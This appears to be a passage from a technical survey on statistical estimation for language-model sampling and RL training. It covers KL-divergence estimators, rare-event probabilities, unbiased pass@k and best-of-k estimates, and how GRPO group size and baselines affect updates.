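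They also tested dropping every prompt with no passes in the initial sample. With n = 8, this cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy of any run in that comparison. Prompt B would have a 66% chance of being dropped, although the model can solve it.

In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to completions from a copy of the model that is up to 400 updates behind the one being trained. They empty the store of completions whenever they update that copy, so each estimate of V uses samples from only one distribution.

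### KL divergence between two models

The KL divergence between a trained model and its original is an average of log-ratios, each being the trained model's log-probability minus the original's. The plain sample average is therefore an unbiased estimate, although it can be negative.

John Schulman proposed an alternative that is never negative. Write ρ for the original model's probability of a completion divided by the trained model's. The estimate averages:

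(ρ − 1) − ln ρ

The second part, −ln ρ, is the plain log-ratio. The first part, ρ − 1, has mean zero because Σ P(y) · ρ(y), where P is the trained model, is the sum of the original model's probabilities, which is 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased, like the plain log-ratio, as long as the trained model can produce every completion that the original can. Top-k sampling may break this condition, and the estimate is then too low. The whole expression can't be negative because ln ρ is never greater than ρ − 1.

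For example, suppose the trained model answers Jupiter, jupiter and Saturn with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original model with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The true divergence is 0.030 nats. The three plain log-ratios are 0.22, 0 and −0.41, and Schulman's values are 0.023, 0 and 0.095. Both average 0.030, but their standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.034. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes about 6,100 completions with the plain average and 120 with Schulman's.

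This advantage disappears when the models are far apart. If the log-ratio has a normal distribution with mean K, its variance must be 2K because ρ averages 1. The variance of Schulman's version is then exp(2K) − 1 − 2K.

| True KL divergence (nats) | Standard deviation, plain log-ratio | Standard deviation, Schulman's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
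| 5 | 3.2 | 148 |

The two are equal at a divergence of about 0.63 nats. At a divergence of 0.1 and n = 16, the plain average is negative 19% of the time. Schulman's version contains an average of exponentials, so at a divergence of 5 it has the same problem as V. Most small samples miss the completions with large ρ, so the average of ρ is close to 0 instead of 1. The estimate is then typically about 1 nat too low, and rare, enormous estimates make up the difference.

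GRPO applies the formula to each token separately, where the two models' probabilities are usually closer. If the completions come from the current model, the sum over tokens is still an unbiased estimate of the divergence for the whole completion. Other ways to reduce the variance include exact calculations at each token. But Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, based on earlier experiments, that an unbiased estimate of the penalty can still give a biased gradient.

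Their paper analyses clipping each log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ, another common way to control extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward minus β times the clipped log-ratio lies in an interval of length 1 + 2βτ. The bound on the sampling error is proportional to that length. Clipping also biases the average, and sampling more completions doesn't remove that bias.

In the normal example with a true divergence of 5 nats, the clipped average converges to 4.92 when τ = 10 and to 3.74 when τ = 5. If β = 0.1, lowering τ from 10 to 5 cuts the bound on the sampling error by a third. With a large sample, that reduction isn't worth the added bias, because the sampling error would be small anyway.

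Tang and colleagues derive a threshold that minimises the sum of the two bounds. It clips a fraction of completions equal to:

2 · ( √(ln(4/α)/(2m)) + √(ln(4/α)/(2mn)) )

Here m is the number of prompts and α is the allowed chance of error. For m = 1,000, n = 16 and α = 0.05, the rule clips the largest 12% of log-ratios. With 10 prompts, the formula exceeds 1, so τ becomes zero and the penalty disappears. The rule balances cautious upper limits on the errors rather than the errors themselves, so it can clip far too much. It is also described as a heuristic if the same sample both sets τ and provides the estimate.

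### Corrections and bounds for the logarithm

Once n is well above the threshold, doubling the sample roughly halves the bias of the logarithm, and an evaluator can also correct for the bias. The simplest correction adds v/(2nμ²), estimated from the sample mean and the sample variance (dividing by n − 1). But when all the weights are positive, the sample variance can't exceed n times the squared sample mean, so the correction is never more than half a nat. For prompt A at β = 0.2 with 100 completions, it adds at most 0.1 to an estimate of V that is 0.81 too low on average.

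The jackknife, described earlier for entropy, has no such limit, but it can overshoot badly. In the example with two kinds of chain of thought, suppose one of four sampled chains is good. The true value is −0.80. The uncorrected estimate is −1.49, the first-order correction gives −0.99, and the jackknife gives +1.93, which corresponds to a probability of 6.9. Averaged over all possible samples of four, the jackknife is 0.52 nats too high, the uncorrected estimate is 0.41 too low, and the first-order correction is 0.21 too low. If all the weights but one are exactly zero, the jackknife fails because it requires the logarithm of zero.

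A lower bound follows easily from Markov's inequality. The average of positive weights has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its true mean. Since ln 20 is about 3, the estimated logarithm minus 3 is below the true value at least 95% of the time, for every n and every distribution. For V, the lower bound is the estimate minus 3β. Any trained model gives another lower bound, because its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model can't exceed V.

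Upper bounds need more information, because a completion missing from the sample could have a very large weight. If rewards are pass/fail, an interval for p gives an interval for V. For example, after eight failures in eight completions, the earlier Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 0.37 for p gives 0 to 0.61 for V at β = 0.5.

Another kind of upper bound uses samples from the reward-weighted distribution. The average of exp(−r/β) over those completions is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so minus its logarithm overestimates ln Z on average. When rewards have a known maximum, an evaluator can get such samples by drawing completions from the original model and keeping each with probability exp((r − maximum)/β). For prompt B at β = 0.5, this takes about 5.6 completions per sample kept. Prompt A has no maximum reward, so this method isn't available.

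## How many completions does it take to measure rare or best outcomes?

With n completions, the smallest nonzero pass rate an evaluator can observe is 1/n. An outcome with a probability far below 1/n will almost always have an observed rate of zero. With 100 completions, an outcome with probability 0.001 fails to appear 90% of the time, and one with probability 0.00001 fails to appear 99.9% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an evaluator who observes an average of zero can't tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

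A small sample can also miss the best outcomes. The best of 1,000 completions usually comes from the top fraction of a percent of the distribution, and a sample of 100 may contain no completions from that range.

### What zero events in n completions rule out

If an outcome has probability p, the chance that n independent completions all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees no events can reject, at 95% confidence, every p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The upper bound is therefore the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

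upper bound ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 100 completions it gives 0.03, and the exact bound is 0.0295. For ten completions it gives 0.30, and the exact bound is 0.26. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives nearly the same bound. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval described earlier allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/n.

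By the same equation, about 3/p completions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, but one event gives a poor estimate of p. The standard error of the observed rate, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). For small p, this is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of events, so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 events, however rare they are.

| True probability | Completions for a 95% chance of at least one event | Completions for a 10% relative standard error |
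|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 10 million |

If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, 3,000 completions contain it three times on average, and the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 58%. Getting a 95% margin of error equal to 10% of the probability, which is stricter than a 10% relative standard error, would take about 384,000 completions.

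### An unbiased estimate of pass@k

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k completions, equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single completion succeeds. An evaluator can estimate it by drawing n completions, counting the successes c, and calculating the fraction of all possible subsets of k completions that contain at least one success. This is more efficient than repeatedly drawing k new completions and checking for a success, because it can use each completion in many subsets.

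There are C(n, k) such subsets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A subset contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and C(n − c, k) subsets do. The fraction of subsets with at least one success is:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Any k of the n independent completions are also independent, so each subset of size k contains a success with probability pass@k. The fraction of these subsets that contain a success is therefore an unbiased estimate of pass@k, even though the subsets overlap. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the same estimate as the chance that a randomly selected subset of k runs contains a success, given the total number of successes.

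The plug-in estimate substitutes the observed pass rate, c/n, for the true pass rate, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. The unbiased estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50, because the one successful completion is in half of the subsets of five.

If p is 0.1, the plug-in answer of 0.41 is exactly right here, but over repeated samples the plug-in estimate averages 0.35, while the unbiased estimate averages 0.41. The ten completions contain no success 35% of the time, and both estimates are then zero. The unbiased formula compensates by giving higher values when there are successes. The plug-in estimate is too low on average whenever k is above 1 and p is strictly between 0 and 1, because 1 − (1 − x)^k is a concave function of x.

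For this one prompt, the plug-in estimate has the lower mean squared error (0.086 against 0.107) because it varies less. When an evaluator averages over seven or more prompts like this one, the unbiased estimate has the lower error.

With n = k completions, the estimate is unbiased but very noisy, because there is only one subset and the estimate is either 0 or 1. Prompt B has a success probability of 0.05, so its true pass@10 is 0.40. The standard error of the estimate is 0.49 with ten completions, 0.14 with 100, and 0.04 with 1,000.

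### Why one study drew over 16,000 completions per problem

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used this estimate to try to predict the pass@k of an expensive model from cheaper ones, for k up to 10,000. They credit the estimate to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on code generation. They sampled from Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several stages of training. They used 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and 128 from the harder MATH.

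For each problem and model version, they drew at least 2^14 (16,384) completions so that n would exceed the largest k. They then continued until they had ten successes or had drawn 2^15 (32,768) completions. They also note the resolution limit, which matters because small, partly trained models almost never solve some of these problems. They collected about 500 million completions for GSM8K and 400 million for MATH, and they write that more would probably have helped.

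Even with these samples, estimates for individual problems are uncertain. A problem with a success probability of 0.0001 has a true pass@10,000 of 0.63, and with 32,768 completions the standard error of its estimate is about 0.22. If none of the 32,768 completions succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, but by the rule of three the success probability could be as high as 0.00009 and pass@10,000 as high as 0.60. Averaging over 128 problems reduces the random error considerably.

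Stopping at ten successes causes the same kind of bias as stopping at the first pass, but the bias is much smaller. It is largest for problems with a success probability near 0.0004, where the average pass rate is too high by about 8% of its true value. It is negligible for problems that nearly always reach ten successes within the first 16,384 completions.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the computing time for GSM8K at more than 81,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, at a cost of over $112,000. Their calculation seems to contain an error, because the text assumes 32,000 completions per problem but the formula uses 320,000. With 32,000, the same formula gives about 8,100 hours and $11,000.

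### The expected reward of the best of k

People often sample several completions and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The subset method also works for the expected reward of that choice. Sort the n rewards from lowest to highest. The completion in position i is the best of a subset if the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 positions below it, which happens in C(i − 1, k − 1) subsets. The estimate is a weighted sum:

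best-of-k estimate = Σ [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] · (reward in position i)

Suppose four completions have rewards 1, 2, 4 and 9, and k = 2. Of the six possible pairs, one has a best reward of 2, two have a best reward of 4 and three have a best reward of 9, so the estimate is (2 + 8 + 27)/6 = 6.17. The plug-in estimate is lower, at 5.63, because it treats the sample as the whole distribution and draws with replacement, so it can draw the same completion twice.

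For prompt A, the best of eight completions has an expected reward of 1.42. With n = 8, the unbiased estimate is the highest reward in the sample, and its standard error is 0.61. The plug-in estimate is too low on average, at 1.18. With pass/fail rewards, the best-of-k formula reduces to the one for pass@k.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied how far one can trust an imperfect reward model to pick answers. They used a two-model version of the formula, which they credit to Nakano and colleagues (2021). A small reward model ranked the completions, and a larger one, standing in for human judgement, supplied the rewards used in the sum. The calculation is otherwise the same.

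The method allowed the same completions to be used for every k up to 12,500. Generating and scoring 12,500 completions for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 processors. The top-ranked completion has a weight of k/n in the sum, so at k = n = 12,500 each prompt's estimate depends on that completion alone. The precision at the largest values of k comes from averaging over the 1,000 prompts.

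### Why neither estimate goes beyond k = n

When k is larger than n, a sample of n completions has no subsets of size k, and no other formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass@k. The expected value of any estimate from n pass/fail results is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can't agree for every p.

The plug-in formula still gives an estimate for k > n, but it can be badly wrong. If all ten of ten completions fail, the formula gives a pass@100 of zero, but the data are also consistent with a success probability of 0.2, for which pass@100 is practically 1.

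With graded rewards, the error can be arbitrarily large. The earlier speed-up prompt has a 0.1% chance of a reward of 1,000. For that prompt, the best of 1,000 completions has an expected reward of about 633, but the plug-in estimate from 100 completions is usually 1.

If rewards are continuous, so that ties don't occur, the best of k completions beats one fresh completion with probability k/(k + 1) for any model and prompt, because each of the k + 1 completions is equally likely to have the highest reward. An evaluator therefore knows the best completion's expected rank before sampling, but needs data or assumptions to convert that rank into a reward.

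Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use ranks to predict what a second batch of completions would add. Write u for the chance that a fresh completion scores below the best reward so far. For a second batch of k completions, the expected increase in this chance is:

1 − u − (1 − u^(k+1))/(k + 1)

If u = 0.89 and k = 8, the expected gain is 0.038. Since u isn't known for a new prompt, they use a regression fitted on other prompts to predict a Beta distribution for u from the first batch's rewards. Their formula assumes independent completions and continuous rewards. With pass/fail rewards, the gain has to be calculated from the discrete distribution.

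### Fitting a Beta distribution to many prompts

If a benchmark has many prompts, an evaluator can assume that their success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The completions from all the prompts together then determine two numbers, and those two numbers give the benchmark's average pass@k for any k. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives the formula:

1 − pass@k = β/(α + β) · (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) · … · (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

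For large k, this falls in proportion to k^(−α), so the result depends on how many prompts have success probabilities close to zero, and a small sample can't measure probabilities that low. The table compares two Beta distributions with the same average success probability.

| k | Average pass@k, α = 0.5 and β = 2 | Average pass@k, α = 0.25 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
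| 100 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Halving the share of failed attempts eventually requires a k four times as large in the first case and sixteen times as large in the second.

The method mainly suits benchmark averages. For a single prompt, the fitted distribution acts as a prior, and it strongly affects the estimate if the prompt has few completions. After ten failures in ten completions, the first distribution in the table gives an expected pass@100 of 0.68 and the second gives 0.44.

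*Few Trials, Many Metrics* also considers mixtures of several Beta distributions. In 95% of its fits to repeated tasks, a single Beta distribution was enough according to the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. This only weakly supports extrapolation, because a few trials per task may be too little data to justify a second component even if one exists.

The fitting procedure also affects the estimates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) examines an earlier method that binned measured pass rates, partly to handle the many problems with no successes. The bins were wider for small values, which consistently biased the fitted success probabilities downwards. A likelihood based on success counts doesn't need bins, because it gives the probability of zero successes in n samples directly from α and β.

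### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the values above a high threshold approximately follow a curve from the same small family, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. An evaluator can fit such a curve to the highest sampled scores and use it to estimate the maximum score in a much larger sample.

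According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), Jones and colleagues (2025) use this theory to forecast how often rare behaviour will appear in deployment. They score each query by the probability that repeated sampling from it produces the behaviour. They then use the scores from a small evaluation set to forecast how the risk grows as the number of queries becomes much larger.

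The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed shape of the tail. With the simplest shape, an exponential, the expected maximum rises by the same amount each time the sample grows tenfold. For prompt A, it rises from 1.54 at ten completions to 2.51 at 100, so an exponential tail would predict 4.45 at 10,000. The true value is 3.85, because a normal distribution's tail thins out faster than an exponential one. More flexible curves can adjust for this, but they have an extra parameter to estimate from the same few high scores. No curve helps for the speed-up prompt, because the ordinary rewards give no information about the rare one.

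### Sampling from a distribution where the event is common

Importance sampling, introduced earlier for normalising constants, can also estimate the probability of a rare event. The evaluator samples completions from a second model that produces the event more often. Each completion with the event counts as the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the second model, and every other completion counts as zero. The average of these values is unbiased as long as the second model can produce every completion in which the event occurs.

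Suppose the event has a probability of 0.00001 under the original model and 0.1 under the second. If all completions with the event have the same weight, a 10% relative standard error takes only 900 completions instead of 10 million. But the weights usually vary. If their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the number rises to about 2,600. It is about 54,500 at 2 nats and 8.1 million at 3 nats, where nearly all the benefit is gone. Long completions make this worse because small differences between the two models on each token add up.

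Parulekar and Liu report that Angell and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate the probability of harmful completions to fixed prompts, with far fewer samples than plain sampling requires. If the second model rarely produces some common form of the event, the estimate can be too low and still look precise, as with normalising constants.

### Tests on small models

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on a related problem: estimating how often a model's most probable next token is a particular target token when the input is drawn at random. Only the input was random, since the model always chose its most probable token. They used eight input distributions and Transformers with one, two and four layers, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. They compared the estimates with reference values from about 4.3 billion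 random inputs.

Two of their methods used importance sampling over inputs. The first shifted each token's probability separately, while the second used a random walk that could account for interactions between tokens. The other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), for example, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. It is unbiased only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee.

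Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But many estimates were exactly zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's outputs with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities. Someone evaluating a real model doesn't have those probabilities and couldn't make this correction.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in 2026 with an error measure that also works when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the tokens' probabilities, most of all for the rarest ones.

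They also tested a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being chosen. It discards those below a threshold, replaces them with copies of the survivors, and moves the copies randomly while keeping them above the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions. If a tenth survive at each of six levels, the probability is 10^−6. With 1,000 activations per level, the relative standard error would be about 23% in the ideal case where the copies become independent. The method can still be biased, because the random moves rely on a fitted distribution of activations that may be wrong in the tails.

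The best method depended on how heavily the error measure penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. Splitting beat QLD on all three models when the measure was squared error in log-probability. QLD did better when the measure penalized underestimates much more than overestimates. The measure Wu and Hilton used penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate, so QLD's upward bias helped its score.

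The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. At a probability of 10^−9, 4.3 billion inputs produce the token about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu repeated their analysis without the noisiest reference values and found that splitting's advantage was concentrated among the rarest events, where the reference values are least reliable.

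## What does a small group of completions do to reinforcement learning?

Errors in a group's mean and standard deviation carry into the GRPO update. How much harm they do depends partly on the group size.

### Three baselines

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. These methods multiply each completion's score (the gradient of its log-probability) by its reward minus a baseline, then average the results over the group. The expected score is zero because the probabilities of all possible completions always add up to 1. A baseline that doesn't depend on the completion therefore affects the noise in the update but not its expected value.

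Zhou and colleagues compare three choices of baseline: none, the average reward of the other n − 1 completions in the group, and the true mean reward. Nobody knows the true mean in practice, so it serves as a benchmark.

A simple case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose rewards are pass/fail and scores are unrelated to rewards, which is roughly right when single scores are mostly noise. Let S be the average squared length of a score. The variance of the update, summed over all parameters, is then:

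- with no baseline, pS/n
- with the average of the other completions, p(1 − p)S/(n − 1)
- with the true mean, p(1 − p)S/n

The table gives these variances for n = 8, as multiples of the variance with the true mean.

| Baseline | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Average of the other seven | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| True mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using the average of the other completions as the baseline gives the update 14% more variance here than using the true mean, whatever the success probability p. Using no baseline adds much more variance on easy prompts, but slightly less on prompt B. In this simple case, the average of the other completions beats no baseline only if p is above 1/n. The advantage of no baseline at lower p depends on failures having a reward of 0. If the checker gave −1 for a fail and 1 for a pass, the update for prompt B without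 a baseline would have 5.3 times the variance of the true-mean version.

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the completion itself. Write b for the average of the other rewards. The rewards in the group add up to r + (n − 1)b, so:

r − group mean = (n − 1)/n · (r − b)

Including a completion's reward in the mean subtracted from it only shrinks the update, by half at n = 2 and by an eighth at n = 8. A higher learning rate cancels this. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) multiplies by n/(n − 1) instead. The factor would matter if group sizes differed within a batch, because a prompt with two completions would get about half the weight of a prompt with 16.

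### The update as an average over pairs

Zhou and colleagues show that the update with the average of the others as its baseline is a U-statistic, meaning an average of one formula over all subsets of a fixed size. The unbiased estimate of pass@k is another example. Here the subsets are pairs of completions, and each pair contributes:

½ · (difference between their scores) · (difference between their rewards)

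With pass/fail rewards, a pair of completions contributes only if one passes and the other fails. A group of eight completions has 28 pairs. If four completions pass, 16 of those pairs contribute, and if only one passes, seven do.

A classical result, the Hoeffding decomposition, splits such an average into three parts. For the GRPO update, they are the true gradient, the error that the true-mean baseline would also make, and a remainder that comes from the pairs. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up. For bounded rewards, the result is:

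mean squared error = (mean squared error with the true mean) + (a term of order 1/n²)

The error with the true mean is of order 1/n, and the remainder shrinks faster, so it matters less as the group grows. In the simple case above, the remainder is p(1 − p)S/(n(n − 1)), which is 14% of the true-mean error at n = 8 and 1.6% at n = 64.

They checked this on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in its base form, instruction-tuned, and instruction-tuned with worked examples in the prompt. In every case, the group mean gave a smaller error than using no baseline. Its error was close to that of the true mean at n = 8 and almost indistinguishable from it at 32 and 64. Even a perfect trained critic could therefore do little to improve the baseline at those sizes.

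### The best group size for a fixed number of completions

A training step uses m prompts with n completions each, and the prompts are a random sample too. The error of the whole update is then:

c₁/m + c₂/(mn) + c₃/(mn²)

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, c₂ measures the noise within prompts, and c₃ covers the remainder from the pairs. If the total number of completions N = mn is fixed, the error becomes:

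(c₁n + c₂ + c₃/n) / N

Larger groups raise the first term, because they allow fewer prompts, and lower the last term. The best group size is √(c₃/c₁). Zhou and colleagues call it universal because it doesn't depend on N or the number of training steps, though it does depend on the model and the data.

The error changes very little near the best group size. In the simple case, c₂ and c₃ are nearly the same, and the exact best size is 1 + √(c₂/c₁). The table shows how much larger the error is at other group sizes, for two values of c₂/c₁.

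| n | Error relative to the minimum, when the best n is 11 | When the best n is 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 1.89 | 1.07 |

If the best group size is 32, any size from 8 to 128 gives an error within 8% of the minimum. An experiment would have to be very precise to tell these sizes apart.

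Concluding that a smaller error produces a better model requires further assumptions. The bound on final performance assumes that the gradient is small only when the average reward is near its maximum. This assumption can fail during training, because a prompt that the model always fails has almost no gradient even though its reward is the lowest possible. The main analysis also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the drift penalty, and the reuse of completions for several updates.

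### Training runs that tested the prediction

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with 1,024 completions per step, using six group sizes (n) from 4 to 128 and five runs for each. At every checkpoint except the earliest, step 200, test accuracy rose with n and then fell, with the best result at n = 32. At steps 300 and 800, n = 16 did almost as well. Zhou and colleagues note that most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

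On MATH, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three totals and a single run per setting. The table shows the test accuracy in percent.

| Completions per step | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

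The best size is 64 in two rows and 128 in the other. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from the limited supply of prompts, which their theory leaves out. The shift could easily be chance, because the best size leads the runner-up by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, while the top row drops by 1.9 points from n = 4 to n = 8 and then rises by 2.6. The theory predicts a smooth curve, so these jumps are probably noise from single runs.

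The rows also have nearly the same average accuracy (76.8, 77.3 and 77.1), although the last used four times as many completions per step as the first. If the runs had similar numbers of steps, noise in the update wasn't limiting accuracy, so dividing the completions differently couldn't have helped much by reducing that noise. These results are compatible with a universal best group size but provide little evidence for one.

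### Is the advantage biased?

The group mean is an unbiased estimate of the true mean, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that this changes if we look only at mixed groups, which contain both passes and fails. (This is a different team from the one that measured calibration.) As explained earlier, only mixed groups produce an update. In those groups, the average of the group mean is:

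(p − pⁿ) / (1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| True p | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.270 | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.291 | 0.176 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.388 | 0.318 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When groups are small, keeping only mixed groups (those with both passes and failures) shifts the mean reward towards one half, because it removes the all-fail groups of a hard prompt and the all-pass groups of an easy one. If the prompt's true pass rate p is below 1/n, where n is the group size, every mixed group overestimates p, since a group with at least one pass has a mean of at least 1/n.

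Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts receive too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts too little penalty. They also say explicitly that the estimate is unbiased over all groups. The two statements fit together, as the case p = 0.1 and n = 8 shows:

| Completion | Advantage with the true mean | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
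| Pass | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Fail | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

The pass gets 0.79 instead of 0.90 because it counts towards its own group mean, which reduces its value to seven-eighths of 0.90. A higher learning rate can offset this factor. A fail in a mixed group gets too large a penalty, but 48% of fails occur in all-fail groups, where the penalty is zero. Averaged over all groups, the penalty for a fail is also exactly seven-eighths of the correct value. If the program keeps unanimous groups in the batch as zeros, this common factor is the only bias.

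Unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update, so when they are discarded, the average update from the remaining mixed groups is the ordinary average update divided by the chance that a group is mixed. The direction is the same, but at n = 8 the update is larger by a factor of 3.0 for prompt B and 1.01 for a prompt with p = 0.5.

The effect of discarding a group depends on what the program draws next. DAPO replaces the group with one from another prompt. Prompt B then gets into the batch a third as often but contributes three times as much on average when it does, so the prompts' relative weights stay the same and only the overall step grows. If the program instead resampled the same prompt until its group was mixed, prompt B would have three times its normal weight, which would change the objective in favour of hard prompts.

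Keeping only mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, can also bias the group means as estimates of the success rate. For prompts whose true success rate is 0.1, the average in a training log that includes only mixed groups would be 0.176.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues reweight the advantages by prompt difficulty, which they judge partly from earlier training steps. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks, but the improvement could come simply from giving hard prompts more weight, so it isn't evidence that the original estimate was biased.

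Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, claim that about half of all groups overestimate the advantage. A group does this whenever its mean reward falls below the true mean, which happens half the time if group means are normally distributed. The other half underestimate the advantage, so the error is variance. They acknowledge that the estimate is unbiased over all groups, but argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates because they make the model commit too early to the answers it already gives.

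The figure of one half doesn't apply to hard pass/fail prompts. For prompt B at n = 8, the group mean is below 0.05 in 66% of groups, but every completion in those groups fails, so they produce no update. All the other groups underestimate the advantage.

Garg and colleagues point out that graded rewards can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose wrong answers get negative rewards, and four wrong completions get −2, −2, −2 and −1. The mean is −1.75, so the last answer has an advantage of +0.75 and becomes more likely. Their method keeps the baseline, here the mean, from falling below a chosen threshold for correctness. With a threshold of 0, the last answer would have an advantage of −1. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions, the method improved its performance outside the training subject. Training on coding led to better results on mathematics, and vice versa.

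### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Without the division, training maximises the average success probability. An increase of 0.01 in p has the same value on every prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* is one of several works that derive what happens with the division. As *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows, if the program knew the true mean and standard deviation, the expected update for a prompt would be:

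(gradient of p) / √(p(1 − p)) = gradient of 2 arcsin √p

Training would then maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p. This curve is steep near 0 and 1, so raising p from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 2.2 times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the choice of advantage determines which increasing function of p training maximises.

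A real group gives only an estimate of the standard deviation, σ̂, and small groups weaken the effect considerably. By the identity of Bay and Yearick from earlier, the update is σ̂ times the difference between the average scores of passes and fails. The expected value of that difference is the gradient of p divided by p(1 − p). The weight on a small gain in p is therefore the average σ̂ divided by p(1 − p). The table compares this weight with its value at p = 0.5.

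| n | Relative weight at p = 0.05 | Relative weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| 64 | 2.19 | 3.40 |
| Very large | 2.29 | 5.03 |

With two completions, every mixed group has a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies every update by the same constant and leaves the objective unchanged. At n = 8, this division changes the objective only modestly. The arcsine objective describes training well only for large groups, so changing the group size also changes what the training maximises.

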